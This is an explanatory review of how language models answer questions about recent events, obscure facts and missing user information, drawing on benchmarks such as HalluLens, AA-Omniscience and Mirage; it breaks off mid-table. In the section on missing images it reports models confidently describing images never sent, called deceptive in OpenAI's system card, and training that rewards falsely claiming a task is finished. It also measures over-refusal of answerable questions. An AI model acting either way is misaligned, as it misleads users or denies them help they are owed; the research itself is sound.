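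Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more likely to invent answers about recent events. Google's Gemma models support this, since the larger Gemma 3 27B declined to answer 46% of questions about events after its cutoff. But Ministral 8B, another small model, declined 92%. It also declined 80% of all the questions, including most of those about events before its cutoff, so it seems to have been cautious about news of any date. How a developer trains a model to respond probably matters at least as much as the model's size.

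Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 answers about events in 2025, all of them wrong. PLLuM, a version of the same model with further training, guessed more often. It earned full marks on 8% of 252 questions from after its cutoff and half marks on another 11%. Pęzik and colleagues attribute these marks to lucky guesses and marking errors. PLLuM looks better than the original by average score, although a user would be worse off with it. This scoring rewards guessing, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues also found in accuracy-based benchmarks.

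The high refusal rates may also overstate how often models decline to answer in ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot not to speculate. Several of the sample questions contain a full date. A model asked who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 can compare that date with its cutoff. The question "Who was the man shot outside that hotel?" contains no date, so a model might match it to an older crime.

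### When a model denies that something happened

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The search service Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question, and suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation.

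Commentators disagreed about the case. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, argued that language models are inevitably stuck at the time of their training and that everything added to them works unreliably. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), concluded that the first reply came from a failure to search. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center argued that a company that advertises live search should treat this failure as a product defect.

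The retest doesn't fully settle the matter, because by 5 January the Tow Center may have been testing a fix. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after the editor did and found that OpenAI had apparently already fixed it. Perplexity explained its own reply differently, saying that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it less computing power. *Wired* also reported that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the news correctly, so a false denial was not inevitable for a product that could search.

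A failure to search explains why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it denied the event instead of replying that it had no information after its September 2024 cutoff. Part of the reason may be that denial is often the right response to a strange question. If someone asks why the United States invaded Portugal in 2015, a good assistant replies that it didn't. The model's training data includes plenty of text about 2015, and an invasion would appear throughout it, so the absence of any mention is strong evidence that none happened. That reasoning fails for an event last night, which the training data wouldn't mention even if it happened.

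To tell these cases apart, a model has to work out whether the event could have happened after its data ended. Perplexity's reply included the words "as of late 2025", which CJR says made it technically accurate. But a reader told that the news is probably misinformation is unlikely to notice those words.

False denials can also distort tests. Pęzik and colleagues warn that their automatic marker might accept one as correct. For example, the boxer George Foreman died in March 2025. If a model is asked for the date of his death and replies that he is still alive, its answer agrees with its training data, and the marker might accept it.

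### Does a model know today's date?

Unless the developer or user supplies the current date, a model has to estimate it from its training. That estimate becomes more outdated the longer the model is in use.

Van Adrichem and colleagues traced where this estimate comes from. They prompted two OLMo 2 models with phrases such as "The year is" and recorded which year followed. Before post-training, the answers varied with the wording and averaged 2011 for the smaller model and 2016 for the larger one, although their training data ended in 2023. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models gave 2023 every time.

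The researchers then changed the years in the fine-tuning conversations. When they added 200 to each four-digit number, the smaller model gave the current year as 2223. When they instead removed every conversation containing a four-digit number, it gave 2021. A chatbot's answer about the current year therefore comes largely from its fine-tuning examples, so a developer can change that answer without teaching the model anything about recent events.

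An easier way is to put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 target years from 1900 to 2250 on a small model they had fine-tuned with such prompts. It gave the requested year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses was correct in only 1.7% of cases and otherwise stayed between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the other models. It always gave the requested year, but its verb tenses matched that year only 53% of the time.

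These figures show that a model can state the correct year and still complete sentences as if it were an earlier year. They don't show how often a stated date fails to improve an answer about the news, because answering such a question is a different task from choosing between "was" and "will".

### Facts that changed before the cutoff

An outdated answer is expected when a fact changed after the model's training cutoff. But if the fact changed before the cutoff, the model may have learned both answers and still give the old one. This error is harder to spot because a user who checks the declared cutoff would expect the answer to be current.

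Old answers often outnumber new ones in the training data, as with the Olympic host cities, and much of the older text doesn't give a date. A page from 2019 may describe somebody as "the current champion", and a model trained on such pages learns to connect that phrase with several people. When a user asks who the current champion is, the wording doesn't favour the latest one.

To measure this problem, Vu and colleagues introduced *FreshQA* in 2023, a set of 600 questions on mixed topics whose answers they update regularly. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that pretrained models tended to prefer older facts. A newer comparison by Hossain and colleagues, described in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), suggests that this preference isn't universal. They studied changes of office-holder in four base models that could still produce the newer name, and the models favoured the earlier holder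 in only 4% to 10% of these changes. Adding a line with the date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases.

Phan and Nguyen's own test involves a much larger change. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, went from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province to Ho Chi Minh City. The change has an exact date, official tables list every new address, and the units that stayed the same provide a comparison.

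The researchers first checked which models knew about the reform. They asked questions that named the reform and covered 80 places whose old province had been merged into another. They counted a model as informed if it gave the new province at least half the time. At least 20 of 67 models passed, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Only one of the 26 models small enough to run on the researchers' own machines passed.

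Phan and Nguyen then asked the same questions without mentioning the reform. Fourteen of the 20 informed models gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, getting 41 of 80 right. When the researchers added a phrase meaning "as of" with a recent month and year, the rate rose to as high as 100% for some models. The phrase contains no information about Vietnam, so the new answer must already have been in those models' weights.

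The exact rates depend on how one reads the question. It gives the old address in full, including a district and province that no longer exist, so a model might reasonably take it as a question about the old map. The 11% figure also counts an answer as wrong if it names both provinces, even if it explains the change. Two human readers checked a sample of the answers that mention the old province first and judged that about a third settled on the new one. Answers that gave only the old province are clearer failures, and their share ranged from 14% to 100% across the 14 models.

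The researchers also tested 80 addresses without the province's name, which was the most obvious hint. They put today's date in the system prompt and switched off reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The researchers ran each of these tests once, planned them after seeing their first results, and changed both the reasoning setting and the position of the date between them. Still, they found that for most models a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt.

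This is a practical problem because developers usually put the date in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen note that the standard formats for Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models place it there automatically. A user who adds "as of October 2026" to a question may therefore get a newer answer from the same model. Adding the date can't help if the model never learned about the change, and other studies that Phan and Nguyen cite found only small gains from date hints.

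On a benchmark called *evolveQA*, models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look more up to date than it would be in conversation.

In the Vietnamese test, models also answered questions about the provincial mergers more accurately than questions about individual addresses. When asked what had become of the 29 provinces that had merged into others, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the right successor every time, even though the prompts gave no date and didn't mention the reform. But when given an old address, they named the new local unit in only 40%, 65% and 46% of cases respectively, even when the researchers mentioned the reform. News reports about the reform repeated the list of provinces many times, but the changes to most addresses are rarely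 written about. A particular commune's new name may appear in a few official documents.

An outdated fact can also affect advice when the user hasn't asked about anything recent. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. Its answer used higher US thresholds and didn't mention that the information might be out of date. The example is imperfect, because a new European limit doesn't replace an American one, but it shows how a reader could receive old guidance with no date or name to prompt a check.

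### Asking a model to answer from the past

If a model stored its knowledge by date, it should be able to ignore everything after a chosen year. Forecasting researchers would find this useful because they could test a model on past events without waiting for new ones. Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this by telling models to assume an earlier cutoff. Asai, Lin and colleagues extended the experiment in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026).

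Researchers collected 900 wars, battles and other events from the 13th century onwards, keeping only those the model could date correctly. They then told Llama 3.3 70B that its knowledge ended in a particular year and asked whether each event had ever occurred. The right answer was "no", since a person living before a battle couldn't have heard of it. The model gave this answer 67% of the time when the supposed cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. In the remaining cases it confirmed the event, even though it could date it correctly.

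Gao and colleagues found that models had more trouble with indirect questions, where a later event affects the answer but isn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model might be told that it is 2019 and asked about air travel in 2020, when the pandemic grounded most flights. With the basic instruction, Llama chose the right answer for the supposed date 39% of the time, and GPT-4o did so about half the time.

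Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its result to 25%. Asai and colleagues suggest that the extra steps bring up later facts related to the question. This could also explain why reasoning seemed to help with the Vietnamese addresses, where the user needed the later fact. Reasoning may make a model more likely to use whatever it has learned about a subject, whether or not it applies to the right period.

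Asai and colleagues got better results with a different prompt, which had the model restate its supposed cutoff in a sentence, recall relevant facts with their years, and then answer. GPT-4o's result on the indirect questions rose to 66%, and Llama's average on the historical events rose from 72% to 90%. Llama's 90% may be too generous, since the correct answer to every question about the historical events was "no". A prompt that made the model deny more events would also have raised the score, and the test didn't include events from before the supposed cutoff that could have revealed this.

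The experiments suggest that models learn links between facts and dates, and that a date in the prompt can make some answers more likely than others. But a model given a date can still use facts from after it, and a model told to use the latest information can still give outdated answers, as happened with the Vietnamese addresses.

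## What do models say about niche subjects?

A model may not have learned a fact even if the fact is decades old. In 1963 the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case about a 79-acre farm in Faulkner County, and few web pages are likely to mention the county. Models should have trouble with details like this, according to Kalai and Vempala's argument about one-off facts. Tests on obscure subjects measure both how much a model knows and how often it makes something up when it doesn't know, and the two don't always change together.

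### How many documents support an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' accuracy on each question with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by entity linking, in which software matches each person, place or thing named in a text to a database entry.

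The count is rough. The researchers read 300 of the counted documents and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some useful information. They also dropped questions with a count of zero, because those counts probably came from linking errors, so the results don't cover facts entirely absent from the data.

Even so, the pattern was strong. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, or weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On average, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. Counts of documents that mentioned only Dante or only Florence predicted accuracy less well, and they did not predict it at all for questions where the two names rarely appeared together.

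People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the training text, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

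The researchers then estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily each time BLOOM's size was multiplied by the same factor. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialised system. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 10¹⁵.) The larger figure is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation, and it assumes that developers change only size. Adding more data of the same kind also seemed unlikely to help much. Largely the same facts were common or rare in all five text collections they compared, so combining the collections would mostly repeat the common ones.

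### Knowing less and inventing more

Kandpal and colleagues measured only accuracy, but Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted wrong answers and abstentions separately in *Head-to-Tail*. They generated about 18,000 questions from databases of films, books, academic publications and general knowledge, and sorted the subjects into three groups by popularity. On the film site IMDb, for example, the 767 most popular titles receive a third of all votes, the next 4,100 or so receive another third, and some 7.5 million share the rest. The researchers told each model to reply "unsure" if it wasn't confident, and gave it an example question for which that was the right reply.

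The table gives their results for two models. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Model and subjects | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, popular | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% | 39% |
| GPT-4, middling | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4, obscure | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% | 20% |
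| Llama 2 70B, popular | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B, middling | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, obscure | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% | 41% |

Both models knew less about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about them, while Llama 2 gave more. The last column shows how often each model gave a wrong answer when it didn't produce the right one. On popular subjects, the two models' rates were about the same. On obscure subjects, GPT-4 usually declined to answer, while Llama 2 guessed slightly more often than it did on popular ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference depends on how well a model can judge its own confidence, which is separate from how much it has learned.

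GPT-4 answered fewer questions about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but 46% of its answers about obscure subjects were wrong, compared with 37% for popular subjects. A person who gets an answer about an obscure film therefore has more reason to check it, even though GPT-4 gave wrong answers to a smaller share of all the questions about obscure subjects.

Another pair of models shows that further training can change how often a model declines without teaching it more facts. Vicuna-13B is LLaMA-13B with extra training in following instructions. LLaMA declined 1% of the questions and Vicuna declined 28%. Wrong answers fell from 84% of all questions to 63%, but right answers also fell, from 14% to 9%, so some of Vicuna's added caution was over-abstention.

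Popular subjects also have obscure facts. GPT-4 got only 46% right even on the most popular tenth of the questions about popular subjects. When Sun and colleagues asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, GPT-4 answered Balliol, another Oxford college, instead of Churchill College, Cambridge. Trinity is well known, but probably few pages mention it together with Churchill, and Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that these joint mentions matter most. Another question asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, probably because it had learned that he wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The correct answer is Stuart Woods.

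### Animals and medicines that don't exist

If the subject of a question doesn't exist, a model can't have learned anything about it, so any description is an invention. In one part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 to describe things that don't exist. They mixed words from real names to create 8,000 animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against databases of real names. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to make sure that none were real.

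GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names as real and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet were 60% and 13%. Llama 3.1 405B did much better, at 11% and 2%. The mixed names may be more convincing because each half is a real word from biology or medicine, while an unknown café in a named city has fewer familiar parts.

Llama 3.1 405B could have done well on that test simply by declining often, so its results on real subjects matter too. In another part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, half of them from pages that other pages rarely link to. GPT-4o got 53% right and 43% wrong and declined 4%. Llama 3.1 405B got 32% right and 12% wrong and declined 57%. Most models' answers were less reliable on more obscure pages, but Llama 3.1 405B's error rate on the questions it answered stayed fairly steady.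 GPT-4o hardly ever declined, even on the most obscure pages.

A general tendency to decline doesn't explain all of the difference. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the Wikipedia questions, more than Llama 3.1 405B did, yet it accepted 40% of the non-existent subjects. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions but still accepted 13% of the non-existent subjects, about twice the 405B model's average of 7%. The comparison isn't exact, because one test required a single fact and the other a description. Still, it suggests that Llama 3.1 405B was better at telling real subjects from non-existent ones, as well as more cautious.

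Bang and colleagues assume these models trained on Wikipedia, so they count every abstention on the Wikipedia questions as a false refusal. This probably overstates how often the models decline questions they could answer, since a model may not have learned every fact on the pages it trained on.

### Specialist questions in law, health and other fields

Many people consult chatbots about specialist work, which may depend on facts that are rare in ordinary web text. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well models answer questions about such facts, developed for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and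 other authoritative sources, and the researchers kept those that were difficult for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

Models answer without search or other tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, the grader marks the reply as not attempted, even if one of them is the right answer. The two main measures are:

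net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score subtracts one point for each error. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a model facing that penalty benefits from answering only when it is more than 50% sure. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

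Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, gives the latest results. The table shows the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions for three models from the original test and two from the new one. Some of the figures come from rearranging the formulas above.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
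| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, but it gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but has the highest net score because it makes far fewer errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it must get fewer than half the questions right.

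A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, but more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, which for Haiku were 84% of the total. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the original test in August 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters.

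The best accuracy on the original test rose from 39% at its launch in November 2025 to 57% the following April, according to Artificial Analysis, and to 65% in August. That is faster than Kandpal and colleagues' estimate might have led people to expect, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because developers also changed their data and training methods, and the test doesn't sort questions by how many documents contain the answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models tended to get more questions right but didn't consistently invent less. Llama 3.1 405B is less capable than newer models at most tasks, but it beat one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, on net score, which is consistent with Llama's caution in HalluLens.

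More accurate models didn't always invent fewer answers either. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, previously the joint leader, and that its net score was 13. These figures imply that it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, roughly the same share as Grok 4. When it couldn't answer correctly, it was even more likely than Grok 4 to guess.

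Scores on the new version aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions, removed those that had become too easy, and corrected or replaced others. The company also uses the test in its general ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

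The results for individual fields are less informative. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and Grok 4 in health, so a general ranking is a poor guide for a lawyer or doctor. But Jackson and colleagues show the scores relative to the best and worst model in each field, so readers can't tell whether models invent more about law than about medicine. They also don't separate leading cases from minor ones, or common diseases from rare ones. Many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so a question about Vietnamese land law could be much harder for models than the questions in the test.

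Sun and colleagues compared common and rare material within one field by asking models about academic publications. GPT-4 correctly answered 16% of the questions about popular journals, papers and scholars, but only 4% of those about obscure ones. Its wrong answers fell from 10% to 4% because it declined to answer more often, but Llama 2's rose from 35% to 50%. Both models are from 2023, and the questions concern details such as where a scholar took a degree, so these rates shouldn't be applied to a current model answering legal or medical questions.

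### One researcher's biography

A request for a biography lets the model choose which details to include, while a short question asks for a particular one. The software-engineering researcher Martin Monperrus asked models for "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies himself. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he reports testing 29 models, although the full results list 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

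Many of the false details were close to the truth or typical of a researcher's career. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others gave him posts at the wrong universities, credited him with software that other people had written, or made up research groups and their acronyms. Grok 4 invented awards and an interest in photography for him.

GPT-5's result contrasts with its 81% hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience questions. In a biography it could leave out a date it didn't know, but when asked for that date, it could only answer or decline. Length also matters because Monperrus counts errors per biography, so a model that writes less has fewer chances to make one. The model with the most errors wrote the longest biography, which was eight times as long as the shortest, written by the model with no errors.

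He argues that his case represents average people because he isn't widely known. But a researcher has publications, university pages and talks online, while most people have much less, so models might do worse on them. The test also has only one subject, one prompt and one judge. It shows that several models can write about a little-known researcher without inventing anything, but differences of one or two errors are too small to rank them.

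### Facts never learned and facts not recalled

Sun and colleagues point out that a model may get a niche fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Kandpal and colleagues created the first kind of error by deleting documents. The errors with Vietnamese addresses were partly of the second kind, since adding a date to the question led the models to give new province names they had already learned.

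Sun and colleagues' tests of different prompts suggest that the weights also contained some of the answers ChatGPT declined to give about obscure subjects. They replaced the answerable example in ChatGPT's prompt with one of the same type as the question, such as another question about who wrote a book. The example didn't contain the answer. ChatGPT then declined fewer questions about obscure subjects. Its correct answers rose from 9.5% to 15.4% and its wrong answers from 10.5% to 20.2%, so about four in ten of the additional answers were right, compared with more than five in ten on popular subjects. Some of the additional right answers may have been lucky guesses, but it's unlikely that all were.

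The cause of a wrong answer affects whether the model could have detected that it lacked the information. If a subject is missing from the training data, its name may be unfamiliar, which could serve as a warning. This warning can fail when parts of the name are familiar, as with the mixed species names. It is even less useful when the model lacks one fact about a well-known subject, such as Trinity College's sister college, because the model has learned plenty about Trinity. Researchers have looked inside models for signals of familiarity.

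If a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, a sense of familiarity would be correct, but the answer could still be wrong. Declining to answer would avoid the error, but rewording the question or adding an example might produce the right answer. If the model never learned the fact, rewording can only produce another guess, so the model has to decline or get the information from another source. Standard accuracy tests count both cases as the same failure, so they don't show which remedy a model needs.

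## What do models say when the answer depends on the user?

Some questions, like the one about the ticket refund, leave out a fact that only the user can supply, so no training data contains the answer. The answer to "How much notice must my landlord give me?" depends on where the tenant lives and what the lease says. A model can usually do better than decline such a question. It can ask the user for the missing fact, or give the possible answers and explain what decides between them.

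### Knowing every rule and still being wrong

Suppose four countries have different notice periods for tenants, and a model knows all four laws perfectly. Of the tenants who ask about their notice period, 40% live in country A, 25% in B, 20% in C and 15% in D, but none mentions the country. If the model gives a single answer, it does best with country A's rule, which is right for 40% of the tenants. Learning more law can't raise that figure, but the model could answer every tenant correctly if each one named their country.

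A model could also do worse than 40%, because the text it learned from may not match the people who use it. If most web pages on the subject describe country D, the model may give D's rule and be right for only 15% of tenants. Llama 3.1 may have made this kind of mistake when it applied US thresholds to a question about lead in factory workers' blood. A question that mentions pounds or a postcode narrows down the country, which can improve the model's odds.

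Answering "I don't know" would avoid the error but would also leave out four rules that the model has learned. With only four countries, the model could list the rule for each. But if a medical answer depends on five yes-or-no facts about the patient, there are 32 combinations, and a question or two would be quicker than listing them all.

### Images the user never attached

A missing image should be easier to notice than an unstated country, because the question refers to the image. In August 2025 OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 87% of replies from o3, an earlier reasoning model, counted as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement describes o3's replies as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

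OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for claiming to have finished a task. So during training it gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, including requests with something essential removed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The CharXiv test resembles this training, so the 9% may not apply to other kinds of missing input.

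Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found a much higher rate on a wider range of subjects. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images or extra instructions. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in image tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Some versions tested used little or no reasoning, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's result.

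When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each, it diagnosed disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Melanoma and a serious type of heart attack were among the common answers. A person whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this failure. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 66% with them on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Random guessing among the five options would get about 20%. Asadi and colleagues attribute such results to clues in the wording, knowledge of which conditions are common, and test questions that may have leaked into the training data. As with the tenants, a model can give an answer that fits the usual case without using any information about the person.

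### Can training stop a model describing a missing image?

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that standard training does little to discourage a model from ignoring images. In training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer. They prove that, for the best possible models of each kind:

loss when ignoring the image − loss when using it = I(answer; image | question)

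The term on the right is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. A model gains less from the image when the answers are more predictable. Suppose the answer to one kind of question is "yes" for 95% of images, and the image always settles it. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of about 0.29 bits, compared with zero for a model that reads the image perfectly. If "yes" were right only half the time, the average loss from ignoring the image would be at least one bit.

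The usual training data also contains no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest it answers as though it had the most likely image for the question. Image collections contain many noteworthy cases, which would explain the alarming diagnoses.

Their remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects images to language to match each question more closely with its own image than with others. The second trains the model on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field, and one from a different field. The model is trained to answer when given the right image, and otherwise to state briefly that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about.

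The researchers tested ten models, some of them trained more than once, on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the questions whose image was blank or wrong as if the image supported an answer, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. On MMStar, a separate test with different images, one model's rate fell from 38% to 5%.

Further experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed which training examples mattered. The first three columns of figures give the share of unsupported answers, and the last gives the cost.

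| Examples in the second stage | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

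Training on right images alone made the problem worse, since every example rewarded an answer. Adding black images taught the model to decline only when the image was black. Adding unanswerable questions about real images, with the same refusal wording, didn't teach it to check whether it had the right image either. It learned this only when training included wrong images, and random ones worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

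The training also makes models fail to answer considerably more often when users have sent the right image. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of right images for which the model gave no answer rose from 3% to 15%. If 1% of 10,000 uploads were blank, then at the unrounded rates the training would prevent about 74 invented descriptions but cause about 1,200 more refusals for people who had sent the right image. Results also varied between runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 6% of right images, while a second declined 44%.

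A product can avoid some of this drawback with software that checks whether a file has arrived. This check wouldn't catch a scan of the wrong patient, which is also where the trained models did worst. Ahmed and colleagues used a black image in their blank test, so their results don't directly cover a request with no image. The language model that judged the replies also counted more of them as unsupported than human readers did, so the true rates are probably lower.

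### What a clarifying question costs

*MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "I have a headache now. Should I take ibuprofen?" to show why medical history matters, since ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. The question looks complete, and a user with asthma may not mention the condition because they don't know it is relevant. The model has to identify which circumstances could change the answer and detect that the user hasn't supplied them.

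Questions that depend on unstated circumstances were common in public data before chatbots became popular. In *SituatedQA* (2021), Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found that about 16.5% of questions in NQ-Open, a set drawn from Google searches, had answers that depended on when or where someone asked. Systems of the time struggled with answers that changed often and with less common locations. Zhang and Choi supplied the date or place with each question, so they tested whether a system could use this information, not whether it could ask for it.

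Asking also inconveniences users who would have received the right answer anyway. If the model asks all 100 tenants in the earlier example where they live, it prevents 60 wrong answers but asks the other 40 tenants needlessly. If 95 of the 100 lived in country A, it would prevent five wrong answers and ask 95 tenants needlessly.

Let s be the share of users for whom the commonest answer is right. If users reply accurately and the model then answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when:

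(1 − s) × harm of a wrong answer > cost of answering a question

Asking is worthwhile at an s of 40% if a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as the nuisance of a question, but at 95% it has to be more than 20 times as bad. A question about asthma could therefore be worthwhile even if few users have it, while a question about which country's spelling to use in a birthday message probably isn't. If only a few conditions would change the usual answer, the model can avoid the delay by stating them along with the answer.

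A test can easily miss this trade-off. It may accept only one reference answer and so mark a good clarifying question as a failure, or include only incomplete questions, so that a model that always asks for more detail gets full marks. A fair test would pair each incomplete question with a complete version and count how often the model asks for detail it already has. OpenAI's system card reports an abstention test that includes underspecified questions, but a model can abstain without asking for the missing detail. Public evidence is stronger on whether models decline to answer than on whether they ask useful questions without asking too many needless ones.

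### When an assistant remembers the user

An assistant with a memory can avoid asking for the same information twice. In a typical system, a program reads each conversation and saves short notes about the user, such as "has asthma" or "lives in Leeds". It revises the notes when something changes and later adds the relevant ones to the model's context. The context may then contain the information needed to answer a question that depends on the user, but only if the notes are true and current.

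*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested these steps separately on simulated conversations with 20 invented users. The conversations contain about 15,000 facts to track, and the researchers asked 3,467 questions about them. They also had the simulated assistant make false remarks that the user neither confirmed nor corrected. In one example, the assistant recalls support from the user's friends Linda and Mark, but the friends were Linda and Joseph, so a good memory system should ignore the mention of Mark.

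The table gives results for the shorter version of the test. Zep's software didn't allow the researchers to check every saved note.

| System | Facts saved | False remarks ignored | Changes recorded correctly | Questions answered correctly | Answers wrong or invented | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
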